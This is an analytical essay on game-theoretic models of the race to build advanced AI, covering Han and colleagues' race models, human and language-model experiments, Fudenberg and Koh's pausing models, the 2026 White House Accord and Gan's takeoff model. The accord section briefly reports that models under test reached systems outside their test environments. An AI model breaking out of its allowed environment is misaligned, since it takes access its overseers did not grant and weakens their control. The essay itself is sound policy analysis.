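In a short race, conditional safety makes no difference, because the conditional developer loses ground in the first round and can't make it up by matching its rival afterwards. Detection also does little, because the unsafe developer loses only a share of sales worth 4 per round, while the prize is worth 100 per round. Han and colleagues find that this holds even if a developer that is caught loses its sales in every later round. To work in a short race, a sanction has to affect the prize or the speed of development.

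### Better for whom

The innovation zone is the part of this result that a regulator should trust least. A 33% chance of disaster is enormous, yet two of the model's assumptions make it favour going faster at any risk below that.

One assumption is that a prize's value rises in exact proportion to how soon it arrives. If the prize B is instead worth the same whenever a developer reaches it, two safe developers get B/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)B/2 each, so both do better if both are safe whenever the risk p is above zero. The innovation zone disappears, and with two developers the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 67% risk, whatever the speed advantage.

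"Social welfare" in the paper means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also hurts the other racers, and the short-race thresholds didn't change, but the model leaves out people outside the race. If a disaster does ten times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, then with s at 1.5 the lower threshold falls from 33% to about 3%. (This ignores whatever outsiders gain from getting AI sooner.) The upper threshold doesn't move, because developers still copy each other based on their own earnings, so counting outsiders makes the zone that needs a rule much wider.

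### Why a long race is different

If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the outcome depends mainly on the ordinary income of 4 per round. A developer that is ahead gets a somewhat larger share of the market. But two fast developers share the same market as two slow ones, so together they gain only the money they save on safety.

In a long race, losing a round's income matters, so the risk of detection deters unsafe work. Suppose the disaster risk is 20%, the chance of unsafe work being discovered is 50% per round, c is 1 and s is 1.5. Two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 1.2 each. But when a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 1.8, because it has the whole market whenever its rival is caught, and the unsafe one earns 0.96. Safety therefore spreads, although both developers would earn more if neither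 were safe. Without detection, unsafe work takes over and each developer earns 1.6.

This is the reverse of the short-race dilemma. Han and colleagues conclude that in part of the long-race case a regulator should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less. The objection about outsiders applies fully here, since the only gain is the money saved on safety work.

The payoff formulas assign no risk of disaster to a conditional developer that meets an unsafe one, even though it works unsafely from the second round on. This exemption helps conditional safety to spread. With no detection and the same numbers, conditional safety spreads at any risk above 25%, while safety is better for the developers only above 50%. If the conditional developer faced the same risk as its rival, the two thresholds would coincide and there would be no excess of caution to correct. The reversal still occurs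 in the example with detection, which doesn't depend on conditional developers.

In the July 2019 version, the researchers concluded that conditional behaviour would keep a long race safe and that regulators would need to do less. By January 2020, using the same payoff table, they had concluded that unsafe work in such a race might need promoting.

Han and colleagues argue that a regulator needs to know only whether the prize is near or far, not its exact date. Even that is hard to judge, and not only because forecasts are uncertain. A race is short when the prize per round is large compared with current income, so a developer with large sales may be in a longer race than a start-up chasing the same goal. Beliefs about timing matter too, and Han and colleagues warned in the 2019 version that advertising artificial general intelligence as imminent could itself speed up the race and reduce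 precautions. The model also fixes the number of rounds in advance, although accidents and lost public trust could lengthen a real race. It treats general AI as the end of a single race, when reaching it may take several.

### Penalties, rewards and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two ways safe developers could intervene in the dilemma zone by changing their rivals' speed. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff to speed it up. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

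Strong punishment eliminates the dilemma zone. If a punisher can stop its rival by giving up an equal amount of its own speed, neither finishes, and an unsafe developer earns nothing from meeting a punisher. Safe work with punishment then spreads whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, exactly the range in which safe work is better for the developers. It is hard to imagine a company stopping its own progress to stop a rival's, though a government could impose the same loss without being in the race. Weaker or badly aimed punishment can slow innovation. In several scenarios, rewards sped up development while keeping it safe and avoiding over-regulation.

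*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, repeats the warning that penalising all unsafe work can lower welfare in some short races. The four researchers behind the original model proposed a way to avoid this in a 2022 article in *Technology in Society*, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

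The payoffs above can illustrate how a commitment might do this. Suppose a regulator fines every unsafe developer 75 per round. At a risk of 60%, the fine makes both developers act safely and raises their payoffs from 30 to 50. At 20%, it also makes both act safely, but lowers their payoffs from 60 to 50. Now suppose the fine applies only to developers that have signed a pledge, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. Both have reason to sign at 60% and neither does at 20%, so the rule doesn't lower their payoffs when they are better off without it. However, the developers consider only their own payoffs when deciding whether to sign. If a disaster harms outsiders ten times as much as it harms the developer, a 20% risk is far too high for society, but neither developer signs at that risk.

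### People in the same race

None of this shows that anyone behaves as the model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had people play a small version of the race. They recruited 471 participants online. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 of them, in 172 pairs, made from the second round onwards.

Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round, knowing the other company's earlier choices. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in the lead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen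 unsafe development, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if it had done so in every round. A company that finished behind faced no such risk, however often it had chosen unsafe development.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. But participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

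The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their model. Its members were unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more in a simple comparison. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference is no longer significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, other traits and partners' influence on each other.

The evolutionary model predicts these figures poorly. If players attend closely to payoffs, it gives unsafe rates of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. Domingos and Han had to set β to 0.01 and let players often switch strategy at random to come near the real rates. Payoffs barely affect players' choices at those settings, so the fit only weakly supports the idea that people copy successful players.

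Unsafe play was associated with the rival's last move. For a participant who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.607 (p = 0.002, where p is now the usual measure of statistical significance), enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. This finding was exploratory, and it is weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered, which lets some pairs be more unsafe than others throughout (coefficient 0.28, p = 0.057).

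The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048), so falling one step behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. Without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant. The effect also changes direction for players who had just been unsafe themselves. If their rival had been safe, the relevant coefficients add up to +0.17 for each step of lead, so those players were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe when ahead. Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

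### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, most of them small, cheap versions. Their two-player comparison has 60 records of play for each model, spread over the three levels of risk, and 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often each was unsafe in the first five rounds. A statistical analysis predicted each player's next choice from five facts about the race, and the last column gives the share of the prediction that rested on the rival's last move.

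| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous move. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival, as people did, but was unsafe less than half as often as they were. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in 33% of its decisions, including nearly all of those made when the risk was low and almost none of those made when it was high. This pattern was closer to the textbook calculation than anything the human participants did.

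People's play also varied far more than Claude Opus 5's. Pham and colleagues sorted the records by similarity and found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, while every game played by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Running one model many times is therefore very different from sampling many decision-makers.

The evolutionary model implies stronger pressure to be unsafe in races with more players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the number of players.

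It is uncertain whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models they compared. In the models tested for the effect of instructions, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

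### From players to company boards

A company board differs from both kinds of subject in ways directly relevant to the result. The human participants had about twenty minutes, a £2 prize and no way of talking to their rival, and a setback hurt only them. Directors have legal duties, reputations to protect and staff who can calculate the risks, and they may be able to negotiate. Participants' indifference to whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% could mean that competition outweighs private risk. It could equally mean that people playing for a small prize don't calculate, in which case it is weak evidence about whether a larger fine would change a company's behaviour.

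The experiment is more useful for suggesting what to look for. If boards also match a rival's last move, one developer's shortcut could spread through the industry even if none of the developers likes taking risks, and a rule that made safety work visible could help stop it. Researchers could use company records to test whether boards behave this way, by comparing how long each developer tested a model with what its rivals had just released.

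Language models are a poorer substitute for real boards. They have nothing at stake in the race, and a model told to act as a cautious executive mostly does as instructed. Researchers can use them to test an experiment's wording cheaply before people take part. But an unsafe rate of 17% or 83% describes one model under one set of instructions, and a regulator cannot tell which rate, if either, would be close to a real board's.

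## Whether rivals can slow down without a regulator

Real developers can watch a rival, respond to its moves and think several steps ahead, rather than just copy whoever is doing well. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on whether two firms that care only about profit could do this without a regulator. In one paper's model, a firm that stops can never restart, while in the other's, firms can pause and resume while safety research catches up.

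### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that start even and advance at the same speed until they stop, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent in the race. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can end both firms' profits forever, with a hazard rate that depends on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

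Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. A little more development raises all of the second firm's future profit by some proportion, but also puts all of that profit at risk. The firm should therefore continue as long as the proportional gain from its own progress exceeds the hazard rate. The discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of profit. Under this rule, a firm may accept a very high risk. If its own progress doubles its profit every year, it gains at a rate of 0.69 a year, so it continues until the chance of a disaster within the next year reaches 50%.

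For example, suppose a firm's profit is e^(0.3·own − 0.1·rival), where "own" and "rival" are the two firms' technology levels, and the hazard after t years is 0.05t per year. Each unit of a firm's own progress adds 0.3 to the log of its profit at any technology levels, and the hazard reaches 0.3 at t = 6. The cumulative hazard is then 0.05 × 6²/2 = 0.9, so the chance of disaster by that time is 59%.

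The two firms would do better to stop sooner. When they advance together, each gains 0.3 from its own progress but loses 0.1 to its rival's, so the net gain is 0.2 and the best common stopping time is t = 4. The chance of disaster is then 33%. If they avoid disaster, stopping at 4 earns them less than stopping at 6 (2.23 a year against 3.32), but their expected profit, which accounts for the chance of disaster, is higher (1.49 against 1.35).

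Neither firm can reach that outcome by stopping at 4 on its own. Its rival would still gain 0.3 against a hazard of 0.2, so it would continue to 6. The firm that stopped early would face the same 59% risk with less profit.

The race does end at 6, though only because each firm immediately sees what the other does. At that point, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at 6, its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

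For other profit functions, Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper and a lower bound on how far the more advanced firm goes. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would stay at its current level, the most optimistic belief it could hold about its competitive position. The lower bound is where it would stop if its rival had never advanced from its starting level. In the example both bounds are 6, because a firm's own progress adds 0.3 whatever its rival's level.

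The lower and upper bounds on when the race ends differ when progress is worth more against a close rival. Suppose the revenue a firm competes for grows by 0.2 for each unit of its own technology, and its share of that revenue is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2d)), where d is its lead. Progress is then worth 0.3 to a firm that is level with its rival and less to one that is ahead. The upper bound is still 6 and the best common stopping time is still 4, but the lower bound is about 5.1. According to the August revision by Fudenberg and Koh, the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times before it. Watching each other therefore limits the race in this example, but even its earliest possible end is later than would be best for the firms, and the model omits the effects on everyone else.

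### Late news and doubts about the rival

A developer may not find out for months that a rival has stopped training larger models. To study such delays, Fudenberg and Koh hold the hazard constant at a level above the gain from progress, so that both firms would like to stop immediately if they could do it together. With the 0.3 and the 0.1 from the example, a hazard of 0.4 a year and a discount rate of 0.25, stopping together is worth 4 years of current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth 2.22. Stopping alone against a rival that never stops is worth 1.33.

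If a firm stops and its rival follows once it notices, the firm gets a payoff between 1.33 and 4, depending on how long the rival takes to notice. That beats racing forever only if the average delay is less than about 2.7 years. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain eventually. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second, so they fight a war of attrition in which both hold out for a while hoping the other will stop first. When the average delay is short enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to it.

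Doubts about the rival are a greater obstacle to slowing down. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be one that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", but its founder could just think the danger is imaginary. Trust here means the probability that the rival is not such a firm.

The firms now have two ways to end the race. They can stop together on a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Applying the paper's formulas to the same numbers gives how much trust each option requires.

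| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Equilibria at 60% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 57% | No level is enough | Stopping together, or racing forever |
| 2 years | 65% | 83% | Racing forever only |
| 1 year | 75% | 58% | Racing forever is no longer certain |

If each firm sees a 60% chance that its rival will stop on the agreed date, cutting the time it takes to find out from four years to two removes the only way the firms had of stopping. Each firm now does better by carrying on until it hears that its rival has stopped. Stopping on the agreed date is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.33 = 2.93. Waiting for confirmation is worth 2.22 if the rival never stops. If the rival does stop, waiting is worth 3.33 with a four-year delay and 3.53 with a two-year delay, because the firm spends less time racing needlessly. Overall, waiting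 is worth 2.89 with the four-year delay, which is less than stopping on the agreed date, and 3.01 with the two-year delay, which is more. The rival reasons the same way, so with the shorter delay neither firm stops.

When the delay falls to one year, a firm that stops first can expect a response soon enough to justify the risk. Its expected payoff is 2.25, slightly more than the 2.22 from racing forever.

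These cases illustrate three zones of trust. In the low zone, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In the medium zone, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. In the high zone, a firm is willing to stop first, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever. The maximum probability is the square of the ratio of the odds at the zone's lower edge to the firms' actual odds. With a one-year delay, it is 87% at 60% trust and 12% at 80% trust.

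With these numbers, even instant news would not make either firm willing to stop first if trust is below 33%. The exact percentages matter little because they vary widely with the inputs. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, where stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, the medium zone runs from about 9% to 17% trust with a two-year delay. The lesson for a regulator is that a modest improvement in reporting could undo a voluntary halt that was working. A rule that binds both firms from the same date avoids this problem because neither has to wait and see whether the other complies.

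### Pausing while safety catches up

In the August revision, Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is permanent by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. That reasoning fits a company that leaves the field better than one that delays its next training run.

The assumption that danger ends when development ends matters at least as much. If a finished system stays dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh work out the stopping rule for this case in the July version. Under that rule, with a discount rate of 0.25, the firms in the opening example would never stop, because more progress adds 0.3 to profit while the extra permanent hazard takes away at most 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Higher background risk further weakens the incentive to stop, because a firm that expects to lose everything soon has less to protect.

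Fudenberg and Koh drop both assumptions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm now chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is a hazard only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

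The paper compares two plans of action. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. The pacing profile depends on where the firms are:

- Level firms race while they are below the safety threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race.
- When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader chooses whether to slow down and let this happen, and may race a little further first.

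Suppose the discount rate r is 0.25, a firm's gain α from its own progress is 0.3, its loss β from its rival's progress is 0.1, g is 0.5, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If level firms pace along the threshold, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.10 a year without danger. If they race, their profits grow at 0.20 a year, but they face the hazard. Both therefore prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.10. Another cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.15.

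| Hazard per year | What both firms prefer | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Pacing | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.12, pacing is worth 6.67 years of current profit and racing 5.88, yet racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. If the two are level, slowing down does not make the firm any safer, since its rival keeps pushing beyond the threshold. If the firm is ahead, it can wait at the threshold, but it avoids the hazard of 0.12 only until its rival catches up, and it gives up 0.15, half of the 0.3 it would gain by racing.

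Above 0.15, a leader gains by waiting at the threshold even if its rival will never slow down, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider threats, such as racing forever if the rival ever departs from the agreed pace. In this example, for hazards up to 0.15, such a threat can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is worth more than racing. Pacing is not worth more at hazards below 0.10, so no threat can sustain it there.

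A hazard of 0.10 a year should worry a regulator. Even at 0.09, two profit-maximising firms would both choose to race, although the chance of a disaster within ten years of racing is 59%. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some account of the harm to society, but in the model they lose only their profits in a disaster. Where the hazard is low enough for firms to race but high enough to alarm everyone else, a regulator has to change the payoffs or impose a limit.

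A voluntary pause becomes less likely the longer an industry has raced ahead of safety, even when pausing from the start would have suited everyone. At a hazard of 0.12, firms that are level in the race will pause only if safety can catch up within about seven months, while at 0.2 they will wait up to about two years.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.12 moves from the middle region to the one where racing is not an equilibrium. Public money for safety research could therefore make pacing easier as well as making models safer, but it won't always be enough. When the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards, no matter how close g gets to 1.

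### Hidden models and disclosure rules

In the game so far, each firm knows exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, developers have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, and its rival learns of the capability only at deployment.

A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag before its rival finds out. With a one-year lag and g = 0.5, that lead will equal half a year of full-speed development, and the firm keeps it even if the rival then races. Secretly speeding up is attractive when the lag is long, but when the lag is short, the lead is too small to be worth the dangerous race that follows.

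Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff, whatever the lag, and possible at or above the upper cutoff with any lag. Between the two cutoffs, it is possible only up to a maximum lag. The paper's formula gives these limits for the same numbers as before.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.102 | 3 months |
| 0.105 | 8 months |
| 0.11 | 17 months |
| 0.12 | 39 months |

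If developers typically keep a model secret for six months, secrecy prevents pacing only when the hazard is between 0.10 and about 0.104. This narrow range suggests that disclosure matters less than the paper's emphasis on it implies. But the unit of time is arbitrary. If growth, discounting and danger all ran four times as fast, the tolerable lags would be four times shorter, and six months of secrecy would matter across a good part of the middle region.

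The result implies that disclosure rules have to cover internal models, because a rule limited to released models would leave the lag as it is. The information also has to affect the rival's behaviour. A confidential report to a regulator would not reassure a competitor unless the regulator could act on it or confirm that the agreed pace was being kept. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and follow its research. An evaluator could certify a developer's speed without revealing its methods to rivals. This would also limit a risk found in Armstrong and colleagues' static model, in which close rivals cut safety when they learn each other's exact capabilities.

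Disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. With hidden capabilities, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of hazard, in the weak sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan at the outset. The pacing model also leaves out the doubts about a rival's rationality that made faster news harmful in the stopping model. No paper has yet combined the two models, so it is unclear how much a disclosure rule would achieve among developers who think one of them is reckless.

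### More firms, disputed risks and safety budgets

Both models have two firms with the same profit function. The upper bound in the stopping model extends to any number of firms, because the last one left would stop, the last two know this, and so on. Trust is harder to extend to more firms. If there are five developers and each has 80% trust in every other, the chance that all four rivals would stop is only 41%, assuming their decisions are independent.

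Firms also differ in ability and luck. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so a laggard can overtake a leader. In every period, each player can build the technology, wait to understand it better, or build a less capable version that it understands well and that is therefore safer. Waiting is riskier for a leader in this race than for one whose rival can only catch up at a known speed, but the leader can also build the less capable version instead of racing or pausing, an option that Fudenberg and Koh's firms lack.

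Both papers also assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it, which is probably their least realistic assumption. Suppose one firm in the opening example, where both stop at t = 6, believes the hazard is half its true value. On its own, it would continue until t = 12. Its better-informed rival can't reduce the danger by stopping earlier, so it continues too, and the chance of disaster rises from 59% to 97%. Agreement on the evidence of danger may therefore matter as much as agreement to slow down, and a regulator could help by asking a body that both firms trust to assess that evidence.

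The pacing model assumes that developers' choices don't affect the speed of safety progress, g, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competition draws money away from safety. If racing slowed safety progress, g might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The cutoffs would then rise to 0.14 and 0.21, and a hazard of 0.12, which previously allowed pacing, would allow only racing. Racing could therefore remove the conditions that allow pacing. Slowing down could also speed up safety progress, since a developer that slows down has researchers and computing power to spare for safety work.

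### How a regulator could tell which region applies

To place an industry in the pacing model's table, a regulator needs α, β, g and the hazard. It could estimate α and β from sales data, by measuring how each developer's earnings change when it or a rival releases a better model. Even these estimates would be rough, because the model assumes that the effects stay the same forever and that firms discount the future faster than profits grow in a joint race. Profits that doubled every year would fit the model only if firms discounted at more than 69% a year.

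Estimating g is harder. A regulator could compare how long developers take to bring a newly found risk under control with how long they take to produce the next generation of models. But this requires a common scale for capability and safety, and nobody has one. To estimate the hazard, the regulator would have to rely on expert judgment, near misses and tests of dangerous behaviour. It would also want to see firms' own risk assessments, since firms act on the hazard they perceive.

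Developers' behavior only partly shows how much hazard they perceive. If two evenly matched firms keep to the pace of safety research without a rule, the hazard they perceive is probably above the lower cutoff. If they race, they may be in the bottom region, where both want to race, or in the middle region, where each would slow down if the other did. Firms can also slow down for reasons unrelated to safety research, as in Choi and colleagues' model, where they wait for a rival to test the market.

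The regulator would learn more by directly proposing a slowdown that starts on the same day for everyone and that outside evaluators check continuously, with no fine for breaking it. Developers in the middle region should accept and keep to it, since it gives them the assurance they lacked. If developers refuse, or accept and then speed up, either they see too little danger to want a slowdown or they don't trust one another enough. In both cases, a voluntary arrangement is unlikely to hold.

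## The White House Accord in a fitted race model

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, but it covers safety checks and does not limit the speed of development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applied his race model to the accord in November 2026 and concluded that it will not slow developers down. He took the model's main numbers from a forecasting group's illustrative example, and his conclusion depends heavily on how he fitted the model to them.

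### What the companies agreed to

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
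- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that problems are fixed.

The wording on hacking follows real incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

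The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties, and the companies need not publish what their auditors find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The accord leaves legislation for later, when "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

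On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Nothing the government had released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* The task force first met in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying it had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord.

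The first deadlines came out of a meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. None of the deadlines concerns how fast the companies develop new models.

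### From a worked example to a model

Gan's model covers a "takeoff", the period from the Automated Coder, which automates machine-learning engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human scientists in every field. He takes his targets from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes ways to slow down American developers.

Under the group's preferred proposal, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would cap that risk. Each company would have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that it can stay below the cap. The group's example assumes three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Safety cases might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United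 States ahead of China, which would mean an average risk of roughly 1% a month. These figures are judgments offered "for the sake of example", and the group says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

In Gan's model, each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles the speed of that research, so cutting its share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.

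Danger comes from two sources. Using a capable model adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds some with each step in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from both. Delay therefore lets developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to danger for longer.

Gan sets the effect of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This implies that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

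The AI Futures Project did not estimate the 40% for a pause, and Gan acknowledges that applying it to one is his own assumption. The group prefers safety cases to fixed shares of computing power partly because fixed shares gain most of their extra time early in the takeoff. It thinks time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI models can help with safety research. In Gan's fitted model, however, a month of safety research is equally productive early and late.

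### What makes a developer accept a month's delay

Developers in the model receive their payoffs at the end of the takeoff. If there has been no catastrophe, each has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every business and the prize.

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as how much cumulative hazard falls when every developer takes one month longer. If V is 1%, an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. The hurdle is the value V must reach before a developer will accept the delay.

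Suppose there are three developers, B is 1 and the prize, Π, is 3. If none is ahead, each has a one-third chance of winning, so its stake is worth 1 + 3/3 = 2. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by e^κ, where κ measures the advantage of arriving early. With Gan's κ of 0.075, the head start raises the chance of winning by about 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3, that is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of the stake. Arriving a month earlier also avoids a month of discounting, which is worth another 0.25%, so the total gain is 2.75%.

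Speeding up also adds danger, but when only one of three developers speeds up by a month, industry hazard rises by V/3, because the other two are no more dangerous than before. The developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%.

For N developers, the gain from arriving a month earlier is r + κ(N − 1)π/N, where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here 3/6. Setting V/N equal to this gain and multiplying by N gives

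hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. The hazard externality adds 0.50 points because each developer ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. The contest adds 7.5 points.

Under a common rule, all developers arrive together, so going faster doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize. The industry also takes the full hazard into account. Discounting is then the only reason to hurry, and the hurdle is 0.25% a month, one thirty-third of the hurdle under racing.

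### Speed and risk under different rules

Gan compares developers that each choose their own research share with a common rule that sets one share for all of them.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
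| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the second row would maximize the developers' joint profit. That profit excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers lose by waiting for better models.

The takeoff also relies heavily on growth in computing power. Only 0.06% of that power goes to research, so the takeoff finishes only because the total grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. Gan treats this growth as given, but investors might not pay for it while the models are barely improving.

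The 12-month cap is more realistic for a national rule, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. It suggests requiring developers to devote 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for capability research. For a common rule at 5%, Gan's model gives a 40% chance of catastrophe, and his formula gives a takeoff of about 33 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% for capability research would, and at 10% Gan's model gives a 52% chance of catastrophe. Both figures assume that safety research stays at 5%, so the extra safety research should lower the risk.

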